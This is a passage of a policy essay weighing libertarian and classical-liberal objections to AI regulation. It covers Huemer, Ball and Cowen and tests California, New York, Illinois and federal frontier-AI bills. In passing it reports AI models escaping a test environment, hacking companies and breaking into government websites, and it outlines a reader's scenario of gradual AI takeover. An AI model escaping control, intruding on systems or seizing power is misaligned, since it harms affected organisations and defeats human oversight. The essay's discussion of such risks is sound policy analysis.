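Some of these objections would remain even if officials were honest and well informed. Thierer complains that European rules treat entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of a theoretical future crime. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* similarly puts the burden of proof on the would-be regulator, following guidelines that the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool wrote in 1983 for electronic speech. The American constitution raises a related problem, because it generally forbids the government to require permission before somebody publishes. According to an article that Encode reproduces, this could rule out pre-approval of AI models if courts treat them partly as speech.

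These are arguments of principle, but they support requiring evidence from the state more than denying its right to act. The presumption of innocence protects people from punishment, which includes 20 years in prison but not a compulsory safety test. A regulator can also meet a burden of proof.

Most of the think tanks' other arguments are predictions that officials will misjudge models, favour large firms, keep powers too long or lose a race with China. A critic who relies on such predictions should drop the objection to a particular rule if it turns out to work. Rothbard would still object, because he thought force illegitimate until somebody commits an overt act of aggression. Cato departs from his position when it asks for a better statute.

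### A speculative danger

The R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* compares fears of AI with predictions that the world would end in December 2012, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar finished. In *The AI Future*, a Civitas Institute essay that Cato republished, Frazier (2026) complains that legislators have focused on extreme scenarios while neglecting schools, courts and job training.

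The failure of past doomsday predictions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of extinction. An essay in Lawfare adds that regulators have often acted on risks they could not measure exactly, and that only "the most radical libertarian" would wait for precise numbers. Experts can also underestimate how fast a technology will grow. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year, a rate that makes it nine times as large after ten years.

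None of this shows how much a legislator should do, and a willingness to act under uncertainty could justify a response to almost any fear. Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats is more useful. The British tests in which a model broke into a hardened network are fairly concrete evidence about cyberattacks, but no comparable test exists for extinction. A sceptic can therefore support security rules for such models and still oppose a general pause based on forecasts. Dean Ball accuses many libertarians of denying the risk altogether, and those who do cannot make that distinction.

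### What officials can know

*AI in a Free Society* borrows its main argument from Hayek's last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). Hayek thought socialists wrongly believed they could shape society as they wished without the knowledge scattered among its members. On this view, someone who regulates AI early is trying to design its results before it has developed. A technical version of the argument is that if a model's own engineers cannot predict how it will fail, an official who reads their report probably can't either.

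Ignorant regulators might even make AI more dangerous. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which a small group wants to run a harmless experiment to understand how a model works. An agency refuses the group the computing power but approves huge projects by leading AI laboratories and arms manufacturers, whose requests fit the agency's forms.

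Hayek's argument works best against officials who want to decide what AI is for, because no official knows what millions of users want. It works less well against testing whether a model can help make nerve gas, because a few specialists can do that and the government keeps some of the relevant knowledge secret. Thierer relies on this when he opposes state laws, arguing that state officials lack the expertise and classified intelligence available to federal ones. That is a good reason for federal testing, but not for making a federal official certify that a model is safe. One test can reveal a dangerous ability, but certification requires ruling out failures that nobody has thought of.

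A competent official might also intervene at the wrong time. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in the article on Encode's site, says that many of the most worrying risks come from how AI companies use their models internally. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would keep outside experts from examining the models for longer.

### Capture and favouritism

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Thierer makes a similar point by quoting the government-reform writer Jennifer Pahlka's remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". A safety law that cost every developer $10 million a year would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $20 million. The large company might gain even if the law made nobody safer.

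Legislators can exempt small firms. The draft bill that Cato reviewed covers only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, for whom the same $10 million would be less than 2% of revenue. But a small firm can build a dangerous model, and an exemption doesn't stop large companies from influencing the rules they must follow. Large companies can also lobby for no rules at all, so the fear of regulatory capture is not always a reason to deregulate.

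Politicians may use safety rules against companies they dislike. The Center for Data Innovation expects this of any approval system in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), and Londoño sees it in the treatment of Anthropic. In *Check Before Launch*, the centre-left think tank Third Way also asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after a quarrel over military work, but it proposes compulsory vetting under a process fixed by law. Londoño would reject the vetting but wants the legal limits, because the government already had export controls it could use, and the lack of an AI statute did not protect Anthropic from arbitrary power.

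R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that senior officials have discussed taking shares in AI companies. A government that owned such shares would lose money whenever it stopped one of those companies from releasing a profitable model, and would gain by obstructing their rivals.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Libertarians often cite the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments expand in wars and depressions and never fully shrink back. An article in Lawfare argues that state AI laws are hard to repeal unless they contain an expiry date. The Cato Institute warns that even voluntary government standards may become compulsory in effect once public buyers, courts and business partners start to expect them.

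Frazier calls for AI rules to have expiry dates, along with trial programmes and compulsory reviews. Most of the draft federal bill's main provisions would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Yet Cato's review describes this as perhaps its greatest concern, because companies would adapt to a complicated system that might then disappear. The critics want rules that are both predictable and temporary, but making rules temporary makes them less predictable.

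Higgs's history also gives libertarians a reason to accept some precautions against an AI disaster, provided they work. If governments seize the most power during crises, a disaster that killed a million people would probably lead to far harsher controls than any that think tanks now oppose.

### Laws that already exist

Thierer argues that laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security already apply to AI, and quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office saying so in 2024. On this view, legislators should leave development alone and let the states punish harmful uses afterwards.

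An article in Just Security accuses AI companies of exploiting this argument by telling legislators that general law is enough, then telling courts, when sued under it, that the law was not written for AI. Companies are entitled to defend themselves, but legislators have less reason to rely on existing law if attempts to apply it to AI keep failing in court. General law also works mainly after harm has occurred, so it is much better suited to fraud than to catastrophe.

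### The race with China

According to the R Street op-ed on doomsday, the Sanders bill would end AI development in America while Chinese companies continue and "easily surpass us". Thierer, who speaks of an AI cold war, makes the same complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

Some rules would reduce American companies' lead in AI more than others. Since freely available models are at most a few months behind the best, a one-year pause in the United States alone would probably erase that lead, though two weeks of tests would not. The Center for Data Innovation notes that federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, and a review that slow would be ruinous in an industry whose products change within months. Requiring companies to guard their models against theft would instead help them keep their lead.

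The argument also assumes that losing the race is worse than what the race might produce. That is reasonable if the main danger is Chinese military power, but an American victory would not protect anyone from a system that nobody can control. McGinnis's doubts about treaties remain serious, though inspectors could more easily notice an enormous data centre than a forbidden line of research. China's top spy chief reportedly warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, but a government with that worry may want tight control of AI at home without wanting a joint pause.

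### Deaths from delay

A pause could kill people by holding back new medicines. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, and that a pause postpones this by one year. The pause then costs 3 million lives. With eight billion people alive, it saves as many lives as it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by

3 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0375 percentage points.

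If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the pause breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.375 percentage points. A pause that lowered the risk by a full point would save more lives than the delay would lose, even on this very hopeful assumption about medicine. But if the total risk is 1% and the pause removes only a hundredth of it, because rivals carry on or researchers learn little, the delay would lose more lives than the pause saved. Deaths from delay are a good argument against a pause that barely reduces risk, but a weak one against narrower rules, since researchers can still look for cancer drugs if a company refuses to help strangers with pathogens.

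Some opponents of a pause also argue on principle that blocking progress by force is itself a harm. If a gunman stops a surgeon from operating, we blame the gunman for the patient's death, even though a disease killed her. If the surgeon had retired the year before, we would blame nobody. These opponents think officials who enforce a pause are more like the gunman than the retired surgeon. Defenders of regulation answer that patients have no right to discoveries nobody has made, and that the disease is to blame for their deaths.

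This answer doesn't fully address the argument, because officials would still be using force against researchers and their willing customers. But suppose the surgeon's equipment might explode and kill the people next door. The neighbours could stop the operation without being murderers, because the patient's need doesn't entitle the surgeon to risk their lives. Whether a pause is like the gunman's threat or the neighbours' self-defence depends on how much the project endangers others, which is Nozick's threshold problem again.

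### Would the same reasoning abolish defence?

Economists sceptical of regulation often accuse its supporters of comparing a real market with an imaginary government. Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana" approach in 1969, and Coase made much the same point about pollution. A market failure gives a reason to intervene only if actual officials would improve matters. Opponents of regulation have to make the same comparison, because a list of government failures doesn't show that an unregulated market would do better.

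Nearly every complaint about AI regulation also applies to armies. Defence ministries waste money, contractors lobby them, secrecy hides their mistakes, and war powers outlast wars. Officials who control enriched uranium can also be ignorant or captured. Anarcho-capitalists would end the state's role in both defence and the control of nuclear material. The think tanks generally would not, and R Street lists damage to national security among its objections to the Sanders bill. They therefore accept that a badly run government can be better than none when the danger is great enough.

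The $5 billion safeguard described earlier would save outsiders an expected $50 billion, so a law requiring it could be worth having even if it usually failed. If the law works only one time in five and otherwise does nothing, it still saves an expected $10 billion, twice its cost. It breaks even if it works one time in ten. But if each failure adds $10 billion of expected harm, perhaps by obstructing safety research, a law that works one time in five saves only 0.2 × $50 billion − 0.8 × $10 billion = $2 billion, which is less than its cost. Critics of regulation therefore have a much stronger case if they can show that bad rules increase the danger, as the story of the refused experiment suggests, than if they show only that officials are often useless.

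Officials can also make more kinds of mistakes in regulating AI than in regulating uranium. Ordinary people have no use for enriched uranium, and an inspector knows what to look for. An agency with power over general-purpose AI could interfere with medicine, business and speech. This is a reason to keep the agency's task narrow. In a discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, one participant points out that there are many options between almost no regulation and a full pause, such as emergency planning and reporting requirements. Leaving the gravest dangers to the market is hard to defend because, as Winter and Bullock say, they are the kind of externality that markets handle poorly.

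### Can a free market produce an unfree world?

Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* argues that leaving AI companies alone might lead to tyranny, which classical liberals usually warn is the result of intervention. Many people in the industry have absorbed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single agency that makes decisions for the whole world, and according to the essay they think they are building the means to create one. The essay's main example of a troubled classical liberal is Ball, who is intrigued that AI might one day perform the core functions of the state but distrusts "top-down projects to remake the world".

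Ball replied that a singleton is unlikely and that the Industrial Revolution is the better comparison. It transformed people's lives, often without their consent, and ended well, though someone living through it could reasonably have opposed it. Another reader joked that if being ruled by a computer is bad, consumers will stop buying it. But consumer choice leaves a real gap in the free-market case, because the computer would also rule people who never bought it. Still, a company's hope of dominating the world doesn't show that it can. A classical liberal can oppose intervention as long as rivals keep each company in check, but has no reason to welcome a private world government.

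Goldstein and Salib argue in their August 2026 paper *Liberalism Forever* that such dominance may never arrive. By liberalism they mean markets under democratic government. They compare people who fear the long-run effects of AI with Karl Marx, who correctly saw pressure on wages and concentration of capital but did not foresee how societies would respond. Wages rose, voters created welfare states, and governments broke up monopolies such as Standard Oil. Permanent rule by one group would require an institution with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections and divided government make one harder to create.

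Goldstein and Salib argue that people will keep some influence once AI does their work, because voters without jobs can still tax the owners of AI systems and will remain the economy's customers. Some writers worry that a state living on AI taxes would ignore its citizens, as some oil states do. Goldstein and Salib reply that those states own the oil and sell it abroad, whereas a state that taxes privately owned AI still needs the owners to cooperate. They also doubt that a society could pause for centuries to think about its future, as some philosophers propose. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 350 times as large in 200 years, so the pause would have to block even modest growth.

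The paper accepts some state intervention, and its liberal toolkit includes tort liability, Pigouvian taxes and the regulation of monopolies. It also warns that without new voting rules, whoever could afford the most computers might create enough AI voters to win elections. Its argument is less reassuring about sudden catastrophe than about slow change. Goldstein and Salib value democracy because voters can notice a bad policy and remove the people responsible, but voters can do this only if they survive the policy's effects. They also argue that harms to outsiders are almost always local, as in a car crash. A contagious pathogen is an exception, and the paper itself considers that new technology may put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary citizens.

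## Libertarians who accept a limited state role

The philosopher Michael Huemer, a well-known defender of anarcho-capitalism, had already worried that ordinary citizens might one day hold weapons that can kill everyone. In *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer, 2020), he says he had only recently found an argument against libertarianism that was hard to answer.

### Huemer's argument

Huemer expects technology to keep getting more powerful, cheaper and easier to use, and to remain open to abuse. A jet airliner needs enormous energy to carry hundreds of people, and the September 11 hijackers used that energy as a weapon. An AI system that can work out how to save lives can also work out how to kill people. If these trends continue long enough, one person will be able to destroy humanity cheaply, and at least one of the world's eight billion people will want to do so.

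Huemer thinks freedom has so far been worth the harm it allows, because a lone criminal could kill at most a few thousand people, but that this balance changes once one person can kill everyone. He adds that if humanity could otherwise last a million years, extinction would prevent about 100 trillion lives. His argument hardly depends on that figure, since the deaths of the eight billion people now alive would be bad enough.

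Huemer puts little hope in better moral education, and some simple arithmetic, which is not his, shows why. Suppose everyone has the means to end the world, and each person has a 1-in-8-billion chance of doing so in a given year. Humanity's chance of surviving the year is then only 37%. To raise that to 99%, the chance per person would have to fall to about 1 in 800 billion. Upbringing and instinct have made murder rare, but still far more common than that. If only 10,000 people had the means, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 800,000, even with the original 1-in-8-billion chance per person.

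Huemer considers three responses. The state could ban only the most dangerous technologies, which has worked for nuclear weapons because there are few such technologies. A ban may fail when there are many, or when nobody foresees how someone could misuse them. Society could build defences, but these also require foresight, and destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. When the Soviet Union considered a missile shield, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara said the United States would build more missiles. The third response is to watch everyone, including officials, all the time, so that others can step in when somebody starts to destroy the world. Huemer leaves a fourth response blank and asks readers to fill it in.

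### Is the state the greater danger?

One reader replied that the state is itself an existential risk, because states have been the best tool ever invented for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed that governments create such risks but argued that individuals would create more. He reasoned that almost everyone wants to live, so a large group would refuse to destroy the world unless someone had chosen its members for being insane.

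That reply works only if a large group really makes the decision. Huemer notes in his essay that the American president controls about 4,000 nuclear weapons and may legally order a first strike. A few officials could also run a system of total surveillance, and they would be very hard to remove. His reasoning about groups supports dividing control over dangerous technology more than it supports a powerful central state.

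Another reader pointed out that tyranny would make all those future lives worse. If it halved the value of each life, it would have to at least double humanity's chance of survival to be worthwhile. If a free society has a better than 50% chance of surviving, even a tyranny that removed the danger completely could not double that chance. Huemer's conclusion therefore depends on his belief that a free society with such technology would almost certainly perish within a year.

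Huemer's book on anarchism treats defence as easier than attack, so he expects armies to wither away without states. The two views may be compatible, because an invader has to occupy a country and a mass murderer doesn't. But the conflict shows how much the case for a state role depends on the kind of attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, have more faith in defence. They argue that keeping a technology out of dangerous hands relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads many defences across society. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may later need harsher and less effective measures. Some defences work even if nobody predicts the attack, as cleaner indoor air does against an unforeseen airborne virus. A libertarian can accept such measures more easily than surveillance, since the only coercion is the tax that pays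 for them.

*Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype* reports that Huemer has since written that AI is overhyped, and replies that the length of tasks AI can do has been doubling about every seven months. Huemer's doubts don't contradict his earlier argument, which concerns where technology ends up rather than how soon AI gets there. But they make that argument a poor reason for an intrusive state today.

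### Ball's exception

Dean Ball wants a far smaller exception. He was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) announced his move to OpenAI in July. Earlier that year, he and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, called in the New York Times for guardrails against catastrophe, and former allies denounced him as a turncoat, as Compact recounts. He answers them in *Before Leviathan Wakes*.

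In that essay, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball says he opposes almost all AI regulation. He rejects any pause in development, taxes meant to protect jobs, and rules against algorithmic discrimination, addictive design and misinformation. He is also sceptical that AI will kill everyone. But he wants the state to manage the risk that people will use AI to cause extreme damage, for example through cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power stations.

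Ball gives four reasons for accepting a limited state role. Mass death and destruction are very bad. National defence is one of the main purposes of a state. Companies have too little incentive to prevent damage that would bankrupt them many times over. And once AI models can serve as weapons, the security agencies will get involved whatever libertarians think.

A classical liberal could apply the second and third reasons to almost any weapon or polluter. The fourth is a prediction of what officials will do, and does not show that they have a right to do it. Rothbard would say that a robber's determination to rob is no argument for negotiating a smaller robbery. Ball would reply that the victim may still be wise to negotiate. The prediction therefore gives libertarians a reason to help write the rules, but the justification for enforcing them has to come from defence and the externality.

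Ball's greatest fear is that the security agencies will realise how powerful frontier AI is and keep it for themselves. That would give the government an unprecedented tool of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the technology's benefits. He thinks libertarians who deny the danger will only delay regulation, and that when denial fails, frightened officials will write the rules without them. He therefore argues that opponents of state power should define the state's role early and keep it narrow.

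This fits awkwardly with his remark to the podcaster Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". The two views are compatible if acting early means setting limits on officials in advance, but less so if it means creating new institutions before a catastrophe has happened.

### Cowen's formula

Ball takes his summary of the policy from the economist Tyler Cowen. In Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* (2026), Cowen says he trusts private companies with powerful AI more than any government, but he argues that a government that feels it has no control will "lunge" and take over everything. He therefore wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference", as Ball quotes him. These should do some good for safety and give governments some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much.

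Mill would accept the part about safety. The feeling of control is harder to justify, since a rule that exists only to calm officials burdens companies without protecting anybody. Cowen could answer that such a rule protects the public from a government takeover. He would then need to show that interference satisfies officials rather than just getting them used to interfering. The formula also gives no way to tell how much control is too much.

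Cowen's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a system in which developers kept the security agencies informed about their progress. The companies knew that the agencies could alert the president and Congress to a worrying product, so the threat of regulation achieved much of what regulation would have. Cowen thought this had worked relatively well, because the agencies understood AI better than Congress did and a law passed in 2024 would not have covered the autonomous agents that people were worried about by 2026. But he expected the arrangement to end once somebody demanded a formal answer about what was allowed.

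Cowen's later statements are mixed. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reports an October post arguing that regulation can stay light for now because future rules may become excessive. But he also signed a statement, discussed in Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, in which hundreds of economists, AI researchers and executives call for guardrails and institutions to steer AI towards complementing human workers, a task outside the role of a minimal state.

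Winter and Bullock would do more to prepare the state to act than Ball, who wants to settle early what it may not do. LawAI presents their strategy, "radical optionality", as avoiding overregulation in the short term while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers that a government might need later. A libertarian will worry that officials rarely leave a legal power unused, but a government with no information and no plan is also the most likely to act rashly.

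### Private inspectors

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The government would audit the private bodies and could refuse to renew their licences.

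This keeps officials away from the models themselves and lets inspectors compete to find better methods. But the protection from lawsuits weakens the incentive that Ball says is already too small. A developer facing $5 trillion in damages stands to lose the whole company. With the protection it might lose nothing, so its caution would depend entirely on the certification requirements. The protection also takes a legal claim away from victims without their consent, which would trouble anyone who shares Nozick's view of corporate liability to outsiders.

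AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose and pay the bodies that judge them. It prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The small number of developers also makes the conflict of interest worse, because if three inspectors shared five customers, an inspector that failed one of them could lose half its business.

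The threat of losing a licence is meant to stop inspectors from being too lenient, but a government agency has to be able to tell when they have been. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed inspectors, accepts in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that earlier schemes needed this kind of government oversight. For instance, a federal commission supervises the private body that regulates thousands of American stockbrokers. Private inspection may therefore require fewer officials, but they still have to be competent enough to judge the inspectors' work.

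In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht shares Ball's preference for markets but sees limits to private governance once governments treat AI as a security matter. Private inspectors could hardly do their job if the most important threats and tests were secret.

### Does a narrow power stay narrow?

Events in early 2026 supported Ball's prediction about the security agencies. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on how it could use the company's models, including for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. By June the administration was moving to make its AI testing procedures secret and centralise oversight in the intelligence agencies. Ball warned that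 this could have "very scary outcomes" (Richmond 2026, *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*).

These events also expose a gap in Ball's strategy. Even under a carefully limited statute, officials would keep the powers they have already used against Anthropic unless Congress restricted those too. To do what Ball wants, the statute would have to require officials who fear a model to use the new procedure and bar them from using export controls or procurement rules instead.

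The state also does not always use its opportunities to expand control. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into the websites of the Commerce Department and the agency that regulates American financial markets. Days later, the president and leading AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone, according to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). A government determined to take over the industry would probably have used the incident to justify doing so. The sudden takeover that Ball and Cowen fear is possible and worth guarding against, but they sometimes write as if it were certain.

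Honest officials, too, could widen a narrow power because the threats multiply. In his Harvard lecture *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball describes an urgent effort to repair flaws that AI had found in the internet's basic software. He expects other abilities useful for both good and harm to follow soon, each with its own urgent project. Huemer doubts that targeted bans will last because threats multiply in this way. If the state may act against each new danger, a power that starts with cyberattacks will spread to biology, then chemistry, then whatever comes next.

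State powers also expand without an emergency. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* accepts government help with cyberdefence and voluntary sharing of models, but warns against regulating AI the way many American states regulated hair braiding. Customers face a small risk of lice or infection, and these states responded by requiring braiders to complete hundreds of hours of training, which turned a reasonable concern about hygiene into a barrier against small businesses.

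The history of nuclear power is more encouraging, because the government's control shrank even though the danger remained. In 1946 Congress gave the American government a monopoly on nuclear material, but in 1954 it let private companies build reactors under licence. The government kept its control over information, however, and American law still treats facts about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone discovers them, even outside government. An AI model is much more like information than uranium, so a power over models could grow further. A law would be safer if it covered only AI help with attacks that could kill thousands of people, and if adding a new kind of attack required a legislative vote.

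### Misuse but not extinction

Ball limits his exception to harm that people do with AI. He explains his doubts about extinction in another 2026 essay, titled *2023*. He argues that intelligence is not the same as knowledge. No one, however clever, could look at a dry planet that is about to get rain and work out exactly where its rivers will run in 50 years; they would have to wait and see. Much other knowledge comes only from slow experiments, or exists only in the shared habits of a company's staff, as Hayek argued about economies. Ball thinks even a hostile superintelligence would fail to take over the world, because it would need a great deal of such knowledge, as well as money and the cooperation of institutions that people oversee.

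A reader replied that an AI system would not need to predict rivers to seize power. It might need only ordinary politics, a large industrial base and biological weapons, all of which humans have managed without superhuman foresight. If AI systems could do every job in the economy, they could also keep themselves running afterwards. Ball's argument is effective against scenarios in which a machine invents a world-conquering technology overnight, but much less so against a slower takeover.

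Even if Ball is right that extinction is very unlikely, the risk may still be too large to ignore. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone means 800,000 expected deaths, or $8 trillion at $10 million a life. A 1% chance of Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack has an expected cost of $50 billion. A consequentialist who accepts both estimates can't dismiss extinction and still regulate to prevent cyberattacks. Ball could say that the evidence about cyberattacks is much better, which is true, and that extinction is too unlikely to justify a ban, but neither answer counts against inexpensive precautions.

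A wide range of harms also falls between misuse and extinction. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the AI attacks that summer on the company Hugging Face and on government websites came from the developers' own research and testing. The models had not been released, so no malicious customer was involved, and the attacks were not misuse under Ball's definition. Yet a similar accident that did $5 trillion of damage would bankrupt the developer as surely as misuse on that scale would, and the security agencies would be just as eager to step in. Ball's case against a takeover does not show that such an accident is impossible.

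The restriction is odd for a libertarian in any case, because the usual defence of the developer is that a stranger chose to commit the crime, and that defence applies only to misuse. Ball would be more consistent if he applied his reasons to any catastrophe of a given size, whatever its cause, and used his doubts about extinction to decide how far the state may go.

### When only a shutdown seems enough

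Ball writes that he too would support a ban if he believed an AI system could go from today's science to working molecular machines almost at once. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is thus mainly about what intelligence can do. Soares, arguing for the other side, illustrates the same point by starting with a libertarian demand for payment and ending with a call for a worldwide shutdown.

Distrust of government can even be a reason to support a shutdown. The economist John Cochrane argues for leaving AI mostly alone and relying on competition and the rule of law. A reply to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* agrees that detailed regulation would probably go badly and for that reason prefers an international pause, which requires less technical competence from officials. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre even if they can't tell whether a model is deceiving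 its makers.

A pause would require the state to know less but to have much wider powers of enforcement. Reason quotes supporters of a shutdown who would have an international coalition destroy rogue data centres, by air strikes if necessary and even at the risk of nuclear war. They say that this "wouldn't make much of a difference with regard to state power". Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, expects it to expand state power greatly, because the authorities would have to monitor industry and electricity use everywhere to catch a hidden chip factory or training run. He expects that they would then want to save humanity from other technologies as well.

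A pause becomes more intrusive the longer it lasts. Suppose training a forbidden system takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve the number every year. After ten years it would take about 100, which would fit in an ordinary office. A state that began by inspecting a few enormous data centres would then have to search small businesses, or control the research that makes training more efficient. A pause of two or three years could require only limited power over a few large buildings. A permanent one would need something close to the surveillance that Huemer described, unless researchers first found a way to make the systems safe.

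## How actual AI laws fare against classical-liberal tests

Legislators have so far asked for much less than the surveillance that Huemer described. American state laws on frontier AI mostly make companies publish their safety plans, while the bills before Congress range from outside audits to an indefinite pause. Classical liberals can judge all of these by five questions drawn from their own tradition:

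1. **Harm.** Does the rule protect people from others, rather than from themselves or from immorality?
2. **Evidence.** Is the danger serious enough, and the evidence for it good enough, to justify force?
3. **Scope.** Does the rule reach only the dangerous conduct?
4. **Means.** Would something less coercive, such as disclosure or liability, work as well?
5. **Discretion.** Do general rules and courts limit what officials may decide?

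A follower of Mill weighs the answers together, so a law that imposes a light burden needs less evidence than one that imposes a heavy burden. A minimal-state libertarian wants proof that somebody is violating rights, or is creating a danger great enough to count as a violation. Anarcho-capitalists reject every state law, so it is more informative to ask whether they would let a private protection firm make the same demand.

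### Publishing a safety plan

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a short report with each new model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the dangers from models they use internally.

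The law does well on the harm test. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control. Lost jobs and public anxiety do not count, nor does a model providing information that people can easily find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

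Scope is more of a problem, because computing power is only a rough measure of danger. A small firm can build a dangerous model, and a victim's rights do not depend on the developer's revenue. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", although a pathogen from a government project would kill as many people.

Governor Gavin Newsom made a related complaint in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that it singled out models by cost and size instead of by how people used them. SB 53 keeps a size test but drops the ban, so a harmless developer covered by the test loses only the time it spends on paperwork.

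Disclosure is also about the mildest means available. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the law sets no particular safety standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The state then holds each company to its own plan and forbids materially false statements about that risk. Both resemble tasks that Nozick gave the minimal state, enforcing contracts and punishing fraud, although here the law forces the company to make the promise.

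A company that promises little in its plan has few commitments it could violate. It may also weaken the plan at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. BillTrack50 puts the penalty at up to $1 million, which would hardly deter a company from skipping a $5 billion safeguard it had promised.

SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Few libertarians would enforce a contract to hide a serious danger from the people exposed to it, even if they might otherwise object that engineers should keep to the confidentiality agreements they signed. A warning from an insider may also be the best evidence a court ever gets.

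Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. In July, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, but nobody was hurt. SB 53 would require a report of a similar escape only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Near misses are the evidence that a cautious libertarian wants before the state uses force, and this law lets companies keep many of them secret.

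New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours for incident reports. An amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Polk reports that the act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to administer it and enforce parts of it. Officials will therefore have somewhat more discretion than in California.

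A Millian can accept both laws. A minimal-state libertarian can accept them under Mack's right to reassurance if there is already some evidence of danger. The 2026 break-in tests provide that evidence for cyberattacks. Rothbard would not let anyone, public or private, force a company to publish anything before it had attacked somebody, but an insurer could still ask for the same documents before insuring the company.

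### Outside inspectors

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. From 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins note that neither California nor New York has such a rule. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also stops cities and counties from making their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

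Requiring an audit is more intrusive than requiring a company to publish a plan, because outsiders read the company's records. It is still mild compared with a ban, and it makes false promises harder to hide. But the auditor only checks whether the company complies with the law and its own plan, so a company could pass by following a bad plan.

The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in Congress, would have inspectors judge the danger itself. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and it grew out of the draft that Cato largely welcomed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of duties. The top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. They would have to give a government-licensed verifier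 ongoing access to their records. Breaking the rules on inspection or disclosure could cost $1 million per violation per day.

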